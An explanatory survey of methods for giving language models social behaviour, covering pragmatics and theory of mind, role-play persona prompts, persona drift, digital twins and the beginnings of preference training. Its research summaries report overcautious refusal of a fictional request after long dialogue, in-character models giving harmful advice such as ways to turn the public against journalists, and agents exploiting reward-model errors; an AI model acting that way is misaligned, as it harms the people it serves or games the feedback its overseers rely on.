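# Methods for giving language models social behaviour: prompting, preference fine-tuning and their limits

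## What social behaviour requires of a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It takes a piece of writing and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again, until the reply is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models.

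Training begins with a very large collection of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often many billions) so that the token that came next gets a slightly higher probability. The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text and has no consistent manner towards anyone. Given the text "My mother died last week", a base model may continue it as a novel, a forum post or a letter to an insurer, because its training text included all of these.

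Developers then train the model further, usually in the order set out by Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*. They first fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers, including examples of following instructions. They then apply preference alignment, which moves the model towards answers that people find acceptable. The result is a preference-tuned model, which some papers call "aligned". Prompting comes after all the training and changes no parameters. In role-play prompting, the user writes a character, a situation and a goal into the prompt, and the model continues the text. Prompting and further training are therefore the two main ways to get social behaviour from a model.

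### Three aims that people confuse

"Social behaviour" can mean at least three things, and a model can do well at one while failing at another. Suppose a tenant's landlord has just raised the rent.

The tenant might ask an assistant for help. A good assistant leaves its users better off, even if they would have liked a different reply more. It gives the tenant accurate advice in a tone that suits someone worried about money, and it points out the danger if the tenant plans to stop paying altogether.

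A housing researcher might instead want simulated tenants that behave like real ones. Real tenants get angry, misread the lease, put off replying or pay without comment, and the simulated tenants have to do each of these about as often. If a hundred simulated tenants all send the same calm letter, the simulation has failed, even if each letter could pass for one written by a person.

The tenant might instead send an agent to negotiate. The agent should then be judged by the rent the two sides agree on and by whether landlord and tenant are still on speaking terms. An agent that reveals to the landlord the most the tenant could pay has done its job badly, even if it was courteous throughout. An assistant would also be doing its job badly if it hid such a figure from its own user.

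The two methods fit these aims unevenly. Preference training rewards replies that raters favour. This is close to the first aim to the extent that raters can tell what is good for the user, but it works against the second because raters comparing two replies seldom prefer a sulky one. Role-play prompting lets a writer change the character in a minute, which seems to suit simulation, but the model can draw only on its existing training to play the part. Neither method directly improves how well the model negotiates. A rater who compares single replies does not see how the deal turns out ten turns later, and a prompt can state a goal without making the model any better at reaching it.

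All three aims require the model's replies to fit what the other person wants, believes and is trying to do, which people rarely state explicitly.

### Theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind. The term comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

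Their first experiment raised the same dispute that now surrounds language models. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four short videos of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer froze each video near its end and left her with two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. All three errors came on the problem in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks off a box before moving it.

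Premack and Woodruff considered simpler explanations for Sarah's choices than that she understood what the man wanted. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the video, but they had guarded against this by putting every object into every video. She might also have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, since she had often reached and climbed for things herself. The first experiment could not rule this out. They argued that learned association may well be enough in familiar situations, and that a theory of mind should show in new ones. They also tested Sarah on more unusual problems, including a man locked in a cage and a man shivering because his heater had broken. She consistently chose the photographs that showed a solution, such as a key for the cage.

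### Meaning more than the words

In conversation, the acts to interpret are mostly utterances. The philosopher Grice (1957) argued in *Meaning* that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention. In one of his examples, someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would raise Mr X's suspicions even if he had found it by accident, so its effect does not depend on his recognising the intention behind showing it. A drawing of the same scene, however, would inform him only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle. On this account, a listener who has decoded the words but missed the intention has not yet understood the speaker.

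*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains how listeners infer a speaker's intention from the words. Conversation is usually a joint effort, so speakers are expected to contribute what its purpose requires. Grice called this the cooperative principle and placed more specific maxims under it: give as much information as the exchange needs, say what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. A listener who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can work out what the speaker left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver may conclude that he thinks so. Grice called such an unstated meaning an implicature.

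Sometimes a speaker breaks a maxim openly. Suppose a teacher writing a reference for a philosophy post praises only the candidate's English and his attendance at tutorials. The teacher must know more than that, and must know that the reader wants more. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it down. To reach this conclusion, the reader needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge about references, and the assumption that both sides share all of these. In a different context, the same sentences could be harmless.

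"It's cold in here" works the same way. Tomasello, Boux and Pulvermüller (2025), in *Theory of Mind and the brain substrates*, treat almost the same sentence as a classic indirect request. An unprompted remark about the temperature seems pointless unless the speaker wants the listener to do something, such as close the window or fetch a blanket. The speaker can also insist afterwards that it was only a remark, which is one reason people hint.

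It is less certain that listeners go through all these steps in their heads. People take longer to understand indirect speech than direct speech, even when the sentence is the same, and researchers often attribute the delay to inference. But *Does the right temporo-parietal junction play a role in processing indirect speech acts?* points out that the usual comparison is often between a direct statement and an indirect request, so the delay may partly reflect the kind of speech act. Tomasello and colleagues note continuing debate over how far ordinary language use depends on theory of mind. Grice said he did not wish to fill talk "with armies of complicated psychological occurrences". His account describes the reasoning that would justify an interpretation, and a practised listener may reach that interpretation at once.

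### Inverse planning

Grice's account gives no way to calculate how strongly a piece of behaviour supports one intention over another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) supplied one for simple movements. Someone who wants to reach a place and knows where the walls are plans an efficient route. An observer can invert this planning by asking which goal would have made the observed route sensible. In general the observer has to infer beliefs as well as desires, because a person may take a long route if they don't know about a short cut.

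The backward step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person acts. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if that were the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two for each goal and then rescales the results to add up to one. To get the likelihood, Baker and colleagues assumed that every step carries a penalty until the agent reaches the goal, and that the agent usually takes the option with the smaller penalty.

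They tested the model on sixteen people, who watched a dot move through a maze with three possible goals. Whenever the animation paused, the viewers rated how likely each goal was. One pair of mazes differed only in whether a wall had a gap in it, and the dot took the same path around the wall in both. When the wall was solid, viewers gave goals A and B similar ratings. When it had a gap, they rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

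The best version of the model, which let the dot change its goal on the way, correlated 0.97 with people's ratings. A simple rule, which assumed that the dot was after whatever it had last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two gave nearly the same answer on most paths, but they differed where the latest steps fitted A and B equally well and the earlier detour favoured A. On those paths people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the planning model predicted, while the simple rule made them about equally likely. A test of whether a system infers intentions therefore needs cases where inference and a simple rule give different answers, because a simple rule can also achieve a high average score.

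The mazes were also much simpler than conversation, where people can have false beliefs and may, for example, ask someone to close a window that is already closed. In the models, the dot could see everything, so its beliefs always matched the facts.

### Working out "It's cold in here"

Choosing words is also an action, and Goodman and Frank (2016) use this idea in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* to combine Grice's account of conversation with Bayes' rule. The listener in their model judges each possible meaning by multiplying its prior probability by the probability that a helpful speaker would choose those words to convey it.

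Suppose there are three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. A speaker who can mention only one item says, "My friend has glasses." Taken literally, this fits two of the faces equally well. But a speaker whose friend wore the hat could have identified the face by saying "hat". In the simplest setting of the model, that speaker would choose "glasses" only a third of the time, while a speaker whose friend wore glasses and no hat would always choose it. If the faces were equally likely beforehand, the listener should conclude that there is a 75% chance the friend is the one with glasses and no hat. People tend to read the sentence the same way.

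The same calculation applies to "It's cold in here". *MetaMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a speaker might be doing with it: making small talk, politely asking for someone to close a window, or showing discomfort in the hope of sympathy. Suppose, for illustration, that their prior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The likelihoods are also illustrative, but they reflect how many other things the speaker could have said. Someone making small talk could mention many other things, so the probability of these particular words is low, say 0.1. Someone who wants the window closed but doesn't want to give orders has fewer options, so let the probability be 0.4. For someone seeking sympathy, let it be 0.2.

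| What the speaker is doing | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a remark | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 30% |
| Asking for the window to be closed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Seeking sympathy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10% |

The products add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior, the probability after hearing the words. A remark was twice as likely as a request before the speaker spoke, but the words are four times as probable if the speaker is making a request, so a request is now twice as likely as a remark.

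If there is an open window beside the listener, a request becomes more likely before anyone speaks, because the listener is the obvious person to close it. The priors might then be 0.4 for a remark, 0.5 for a request and 0.1 for sympathy. With the same likelihoods, the products are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.02, and the posteriors are about 15%, 77% and 8%. The window may also change the likelihoods. A speaker who can see that the listener has noticed the window can rely on a hint, so the chance that a request takes this form might rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The probability of a request would then be about 83%.

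If the listener has nothing to close or switch on, the priors become 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. With the original likelihoods, the probability of a request then falls to about 15% and that of a remark rises to 62%. People's interpretations depend on the surroundings in much the same way. *MUC (Memory, Unification, Control) and beyond* describes an experiment by van Ackeren and colleagues that paired "It is hot here" with different pictures. According to the paper, people are likely to take the sentence as a request to open the door when the picture shows a door, and as a plain statement when it shows a desert.

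After computing the posterior, the listener still has to choose a response. Getting up to close the window takes little effort if the speaker was only making conversation, and ignoring a real request may give offence, so it can make sense to get up even when a request is the less likely reading. The three aims again call for different responses. A good assistant would offer to help, and a negotiating agent might offer to close the window and then return to discussing the rent. A convincing simulation of a teenager might interpret the remark correctly and still not get up.

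Zhang and colleagues claim that role-play prompting and preference training largely match surface patterns in language and do not perform this inference.

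## Writing a role-play prompt and checking that the role holds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the effect of a role-play prompt as a formula, which in words is:

reply = f(persona, dialogue so far, latest message)

Here f is the model, with its parameters (also called weights) fixed. The prompt changes the input, which changes the probability of each possible reply. Suppose a landlord writes, "The rent is going up in May." With no persona, a preference-tuned model will probably open with sympathy, then list options. If a description of a blunt, tired tenant comes before the same message, the model is much more likely to open with "are you serious".

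Using a prompt does not improve it, because the model's weights stay fixed. To optimise a prompt, its author has to rewrite it, measure the results and keep the version that scores best. Jones and Bergen did this for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), an experiment in which people chatted with a partner and judged whether it was human. They started from the best prompt in their earlier study, which they had developed by reading transcripts and verdicts and which had passed for human in 49.7% of 855 games. A prompt chosen this way is good at whatever the score measures, which here was passing for human in a chat with strangers.

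### Role play as an account of what models do

The idea of describing all this as role play comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper describes turning a base model into a chatbot by adding a program that passes text between user and model, and a hidden prompt that opens the conversation. The prompt reads like the beginning of a play, with a preamble that sets the scene and describes the chatbot's part, followed by sample dialogue labelled with each speaker's name. A base model only continues text, so the most likely next line after this opening is one that suits the character, and on this account the helpful assistant is itself such a character.

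Shanahan and colleagues thought a role-playing model was more like an improvising actor than one who has studied a part, because the model does not commit to one character in advance. In their example, a user plays 20 questions with a chatbot, asking it to think of an object, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies, but if the user regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never picked one. The same goes for anything a persona leaves open. If the prompt doesn't say whether the tenant has a sister, the model may give her one in the fourth message and make her an only child on a second run from the same point.

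They also concluded that the conversation can add to the character or overwrite it, because the character's description is short and the conversation keeps growing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) link this idea to the later "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues (2026), who argue that a model constantly picks the character that best suits the context because it learned to write by continuing the work of many different writers.

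Shanahan and colleagues had base models in mind. Most people now write role-play prompts for preference-tuned models, which have already been trained into a strong default role, that of a polite and knowledgeable assistant. Much of the work in writing a persona is keeping the assistant's traits out of the character's replies.

### Writing the prompt

Take the housing researcher from the previous section, who wants simulated tenants that behave like real ones. A first attempt might be:

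> You are a tenant whose landlord has raised the rent. You are angry. Negotiate with the landlord.

This leaves nearly everything to the model's defaults. The tenant will probably write full paragraphs, cite the law correctly and be angry in a reasonable tone. The author has to decide four things.

**Persona detail.** Details help most when they change what the character would say. An age and a job help a little, but describing how the character writes and limiting what they know helps more, because the default assistant writes well and knows a great deal. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a template that told the model to speak from the character's experience and vocabulary, engage with questions, offer what only that character would know, and never admit to being an AI.

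A role-play prompt needs to give the character a situation and a goal, and in a negotiation also something to hide. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, gives its simulated users a persona card, a scenario and a point to push towards. It forbids them to sound like an assistant, counsellor or therapist unless the persona would naturally talk that way, and tells them to keep pressing when the chatbot deflects or reassures them. This suits a stress test, but a real person might well accept the reassurance, so a goal can make the character less realistic.

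A few lines of sample dialogue show the character's message length, spelling and tone more exactly than adjectives can. The model may repeat these lines, so it is best to choose ones that would fit many conversations.

**Memory.** The prompt should state the earlier events that both sides would remember. For one short conversation a sentence or two will do.

A revised version might read:

> You are Dana Reyes, 34, a nurse on night shifts. You have rented the same one-bedroom flat for six years. You know what you pay and what has broken. You don't know tenancy law and you don't pretend to. You text in short bursts after work and often answer only half of a message. This morning your landlord, Mr Hale, texted that the rent will go from £900 to £1,020 a month. You want to stay. You could pay £960, but you won't tell him that number. When a pipe burst in March you cleared up the kitchen yourself,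 and you think he has forgotten. You write like this: "just got in, what's this about the rent" or "boiler's still doing it btw". Write only Dana's next message. Don't list her options or sum up the conversation.

The next step is to run the prompt in, say, ten trial conversations. If Dana brings up the burst pipe in nearly every message, the model has treated a background fact as an instruction, and the author might add, "Mention the pipe only if he talks about the state of the flat." If she also reveals the £960 figure whenever Mr Hale asks politely what she can afford, the author needs to specify what she does when he asks, such as changing the subject or naming a lower figure. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to see what worked. The final check should use landlord messages that weren't used in the revisions, because the prompt's score on the original ten conversations may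 be partly due to luck.

However much the researcher refines Dana, the persona represents only one kind of tenant. Simulating a population also requires personas for the other kinds, in realistic proportions.

### Remembering earlier events

A character who lives through weeks of events has more history than a prompt can usefully hold. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) stores this history outside the prompt and fetches only the relevant parts. Its characters kept daily routines, talked to one another and coordinated group activities.

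Each character has a memory stream, a timestamped log of everything it has perceived, done or thought. When it has to act, a retrieval function picks memories by how recent, important and relevant to the present situation they are. If Mr Hale texts Dana about the kitchen, the function should retrieve the memory of the burst pipe despite it being months old, because it was important and concerns the kitchen. This morning's bus journey is more recent, but it is neither important nor relevant.

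Park and colleagues added reflection because retrieving raw observations was not enough for characters to draw conclusions. One character, Klaus, often crossed paths with Wolfgang but had no deep interactions with him. Klaus and Maria had both put hours into research, though in different fields. If Klaus chose company by counting encounters, he would pick Wolfgang over Maria. To reflect, the model takes recent memories two or three times a simulated day, generates questions they could answer and writes broader statements, such as that Klaus is passionate about research. These go into the memory stream with pointers to the evidence, and later reflections can build on them. A mistaken reflection can also be retrieved and built on, so a character's reflections need checking as well as its replies.

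The design is now standard enough that a course text, which shares its main title with the survey by Plaat and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), covers it in a chapter with exercises. The text describes the persona as a short file that lists the character's name, age, traits and lifestyle and goes into every prompt. Later systems have refined the retrieval. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. The system by Deng and colleagues (2026) keeps different kinds of knowledge about the character in separate stores and corrects itself after failures. The system by Wang and colleagues (2026) makes the model recall the relevant parts of its persona before it replies.

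### A practical case: simulated patients

In *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), Ruiyi Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the persona of a patient so that trainee therapists could practise before meeting real ones. They built the persona around a cognitive model, which in cognitive behavioural therapy is an account of how a patient's beliefs lead to particular thoughts, feelings and actions. After a session with the simulated patient, the trainee tries to write down the cognitive model behind what the patient said.

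A formulation like this is more useful in a persona than a list of traits because its parts explain one another. A patient who believes that other people always leave will take a cancelled appointment as proof, feel hurt and perhaps answer coldly. A list such as "sensitive, withdrawn, sometimes cold" doesn't specify when each trait applies. The trainee's formulation can also be checked against the one in the prompt.

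Mental health experts and trainees rated the simulated patient as more faithful to real patients than GPT-4 without the cognitive model. Trainees also felt that they had improved after two practice sessions, but the study did not measure their skill directly. Wang and colleagues note that this would take a longer, randomised trial.

Later, AnnaAgent (2025) gave simulated clients a memory that lasts from one session to the next. *PatientHub* (2026) offers a single framework for patient simulation, which makes it easier to compare simulated patients. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) simulates patients with cognitive impairment by steering, which means altering the model's internal activity while it generates text. The reason, its title suggests, is that some ways of talking are hard to get from a fluent model by description alone.

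### What a persona can achieve in a short conversation

The best evidence that a written persona works comes from a Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator chatted with a person and a model at the same time, then chose which was the person. Chats lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication, and nearly 500 people took part across the experiments.

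One version of the prompt told GPT-4.5 little more than that it was about to take part in a Turing test. The other gave it a character, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture and doesn't try very hard to seem human. It also set a limit: "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints both prompts and gives the number of games in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human:

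| Interrogators | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 111 of 147 (76%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| UC San Diego students | 74 of 107 (69%) | 18 of 65 (28%) |

Overall, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time with the persona and about 36% without it. Chance is 50%, so with the persona they picked it more often than the real person. The same prompt raised LLaMa-3.1-405B's rate from 38% to 56%. Each model had the same weights with and without the persona, so the prompt caused the difference.

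In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the success more to humanlike mistakes than to knowledge. He says the models could seem human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. People had worked that out over many rounds of revision. The test is also less demanding than most uses of role play, because the interrogator had never met the 19-year-old and only had to believe for a few minutes that they were talking to some person. A simulated tenant or patient has to be a particular kind of person, and may have to stay in character for an hour.

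### Drift in long conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual loss of its assigned character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured it over dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They had seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, including the hunter Gaston, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. They compared each model with and without a persona. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about its life. In others the user made ordinary requests, taken from real chatbot conversations, about things like a shortbread recipe or a trip to Lyon.

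The researchers cut each finished 100-round dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, counting the empty start and the full length, and asked the test questions after each cut. Running a separate dialogue for every question would have cost too much. They could then compare the character's answers to the same question at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. A judge model rated the replies in the dialogues for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character.

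All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and they fell further when the user was asking for help with tasks. The characters' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from what they should have been and towards those of the model with no persona. The wording also became more like the model's ordinary replies. At the start, certain sets of words, such as "magnificent" for Gaston, distinguished persona replies from ordinary ones, but by the last round there were 41% fewer of these sets. Dialogue length did not exceed the models' limits, since every dialogue fitted comfortably inside the text they could process at once. Larger models also drifted, though less than smaller ones.

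Models in character were at first more willing to answer harmful questions, and they became safer as they drifted out of character. But they could also become too cautious. Gemma 3, playing a scheming witch called Mary Sibley, gave dramatic advice at the start when asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show, but refused after 102 rounds.

Models with a persona also generally followed instructions less well than models without one. The judge's ratings of general instruction-following are weak evidence for this. They agreed with a human's only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because both replies were often fine. The models without a persona also did better on a separate test of instructions that a program could check, such as whether a reply used enough conjunctions.

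A hundred rounds is longer than almost any real chat, but drift starts much sooner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

The default assistant can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity in conversations with a simulated user and no assigned role. Talk about therapy and philosophy moved the models furthest from their usual assistant character, while coding and writing moved them little. *ContextEcho* (2026), however, tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, using a judge model to score their tone and how they talked about themselves. The length of the sessions or the different measure may explain the difference. Compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably restore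 the assistant's manner, but a prompt that restated that manner helped in every model. Together with the results on fictional characters, these findings fit Shanahan and colleagues' prediction that a growing conversation changes the role a model plays. They also show that a model can fall back on a familiar character when the user keeps making requests such as asking for recipes.

### Putting a drifting character right

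Leins and colleagues tested remedies that need only prompting. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four judge models that had not seen the persona rated 18 ADHD symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. The character was meant to stay the same throughout, so the total should have stayed roughly level.

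| Correction | Score after turn 4 | Score after turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about particular behaviours, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

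The last column shows the decline after turn 8, since no correction could have had an effect before then. Without correction, the model had stopped showing most of the student's symptoms by the end. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than telling the model to remember it. Correcting the model only when it showed signs of drift was not clearly better than correcting it on a fixed schedule, perhaps because by then it had already drifted from the character.

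Adding a second model helped most. It compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction about whatever was missing or overdone. This result needs some caution because the instructions were based on the same 18 ratings that measured success. The character could show the right number of symptoms and still not sound like a student. The target was also the character's own score after four turns, which may not match any real student's.

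The corrections wore off quickly. When they gave the full persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches that included a correction and fell by 5.2 over those without one, although the second figure includes the steep early drop before any correction. Each correction was visible to the model for only one reply. In a long conversation, an author can therefore repeat the persona often, close to the latest message. Systems like Generative Agents make this easier because they can build a fresh prompt for each action from the character description and a few memories, instead of adding to one long transcript.

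### Different characters, the same answers

A character can also disappear within a single reply if the task has a right answer. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the profiles of 15 students from richer and poorer families. Each profile covered the parents' income, education and work, and the student's school, test preparation and hobbies. The models answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, under three levels of described stress. They also answered 16 questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and what to do with a windfall.

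The simulated students' answers to many of the preference questions differed by background. In mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly, whichever student they were playing. Claude got 95% right when playing poorer students and 91% when playing richer ones, whereas among real SAT takers, students from richer families score higher on average. The reversal appeared again when Suresh repeated the test with 45 students and 54 questions. Suresh suggests that training against stereotypes may have caused it, but the experiment could not test that.

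Perfect scores can't reveal differences in accuracy, so Suresh also compared the wording of the correct solutions. Family background accounted for 0.04% of the variation in GPT-5's explanations and 0.4% in Claude's, so students from different backgrounds explained the mathematics in effectively the same way.

The profiles may be part of the problem, because they described a student's background but not which topics the student found hard, and a student from a poor family can be excellent at algebra. The Turing test persona stated more directly what its character didn't know. But direct instructions don't always work. Leins and colleagues cite a large study by Li and colleagues (2025) in which models told to simulate struggling students still did well on the tasks. Adding a role doesn't reliably raise performance either. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), it changed the scores of six models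 on a high-school psychology test by between −1.1 and +2.6 percentage points.

Knowing Dana's attitude to risk therefore does little to help the housing researcher predict whether she will misread a lease. The researcher has to compare each kind of behaviour separately with that of real people.

### When more detail gives a caricature

Researchers have tested whether a fuller description gives a more accurate character by using digital twins, which are models given information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

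*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an analysis by Florès (2026) of twins built from a survey that supplied up to 500 of each person's own answers. Hundreds of extra facts about a person produced no detectable improvement in accuracy. Twins with a full persona were right 74.8% of the time, and twins with only demographic facts, such as age and education, were right 74.6% of the time. In a comparison of different amounts of information, twins with 500 of the person's answers scored 75.7%, and twins with only demographic facts scored 76.5%.

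The twins were also easier to predict from a few profile variables than the people they stood for, which is a measurable form of caricature. Real people hold some opinions that don't fit their profile, but a model given the profile "retired, rural, religious" tends to fit every answer to it. More detail can make this worse by giving the model more traits to match. Suresh describes a related, earlier finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made members of a demographic group too much alike.

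*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that rich personal information helped predict who would score higher than whom on a given question, but had a negligible effect on how often the twins got people's exact answers right. The correlation was modest, about the size of the one between height and intelligence, though well above the 0.08 achieved with an empty persona. Correlation can improve without much change in accuracy because a twin that gives everyone the typical answer will often be right, even though its answers don't distinguish between people.

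*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that richer personas did not consistently bring results closer to those from people. It also notes that digital twins can get better at predicting individuals without getting better at predicting the difference between groups that a study is meant to measure. The choice of model may matter as much as the persona. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites evidence that further training of a base model makes it less like people, and that adding a persona does not improve predictions about individuals.

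A sensible way to write a persona is to start with a short one and add a detail only if it brings the model's answers closer to those of real people on questions the author has held back for testing.

### Does the role go any deeper than the words?

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, as scientists of the time believed. Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether the model also represents this as true. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and score how true the sentence appears to be. They trained the probes on 1,600 plain true and false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

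One study created 15 historical characters in Llama 3.3 70B, by prompting and by several kinds of training. With prompting alone, the model gave the character's identity every time, but its truth scores changed very little. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers also had little effect on the scores, moving the characters' false beliefs only 0.05 of the way from false to true.

The researchers then had the character state a false belief and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned characters stood by the belief 14% of the time, and the prompted ones did so less often. Sturgeon and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuned Darwin who stayed in role but took back his claim about the aether, saying that he was no physicist.

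Heavier training had a larger effect. Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer replies in character and then to describe itself as the character, moved the false beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The probes could therefore detect a change, but they do not measure belief directly and may partly pick up how plausible or familiar a sentence sounds. Prompting also had a slight effect, lowering truth scores less for false claims the character would have believed than for equally false claims he would have rejected.

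A result from Berczi, Kim and colleagues seems at first to show the opposite. Their Personascope (2026) tests a model in role with 30 items and produces two scores. Persona-adoption depth measures how firmly the model keeps to the identity, for instance when someone asks it to step out of character. Value drift measures how far the role changes the model's answers to harmful or moral questions. When GPT-4.1 played Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, a two-sentence prompt scored at least as high on depth as fine-tuning.

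The two results are compatible because keeping a name under pressure is different from representing the character's beliefs as true. In Personascope, GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort whether the persona came from a prompt, from training or from example answers in the prompt, but its behaviour differed. Asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused when given only the example answers, but suggested turning the public against the journalists when given the persona prompt. The Marie Curie persona, by contrast, reached great depth with no value drift, though the measure covers almost only harmful changes and would miss most of what made Curie distinctive.

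How well a role holds depends heavily on the model. With the Voldemort prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 for depth and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Claude seldom refused the questions but kept returning to its assistant character. The result also depends on how the test questions are worded. One measure of how often Voldemort explained things from within his own world fell from 0.94 with leading questions to 0.55 with open ones. A reader of the work doubted that prompting could match training, citing an earlier paper in which the two differed widely on adversarial questions. The reader also wondered whether larger models follow prompts better.

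A shallow role is sometimes an advantage. When a model plays a patient who believes that everyone will leave her, that belief should not change what the model treats as true in its next conversation. For the housing researcher, a shallow role is a problem, because real tenants often keep a mistaken belief about their lease when the landlord contradicts it, while a simulated tenant may abandon that belief at the first question.

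### Signs that a role is failing

| Sign | Test |
|---|---|
| The character sounds more and more like an assistant | Ask the same question after 1, 10 and 30 turns, and see whether a reader can still tell the replies from those of the model without a persona |
| Different characters solve problems in the same way | Give several characters the same task and compare their mistakes with those of real people |
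| Every reply displays the same trait | Check whether a few facts from the profile predict the character's answers better than they predict real people's |
| Extra detail makes no difference | Remove details one at a time and see whether the match with real people gets worse |
| The character has the right name but the assistant's behaviour | Ask something that the character and the assistant would answer differently |
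| A mistaken belief disappears under mild pressure | Reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and then ask a question whose answer depends on the belief |
| The character gives away its private goal | Have the other party ask for it directly, politely and more than once |
| Past events change | Generate the same reply several times and compare the facts |

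## Training on human preference data

A persona works only while it is in the prompt. Preference training changes the model's parameters, so the new behaviour appears in every conversation without any instruction. Raters compare two or more replies to the same prompt, and the preference data record which one they preferred. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict raters' choices, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

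Comparisons suit social behaviour because people can often tell which of two replies is kinder, even if they could not write a kind one themselves or rate kindness consistently on a scale of one to ten.

### From backflips to chat replies

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method worked for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one. They could also mark a pair as equal or impossible to compare. Each judgement took three to five seconds, and contractors made several hundred to several thousand per task, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot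 learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in a formula.

The contractors kept rating new clips while the agent trained, which improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to favour people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT.

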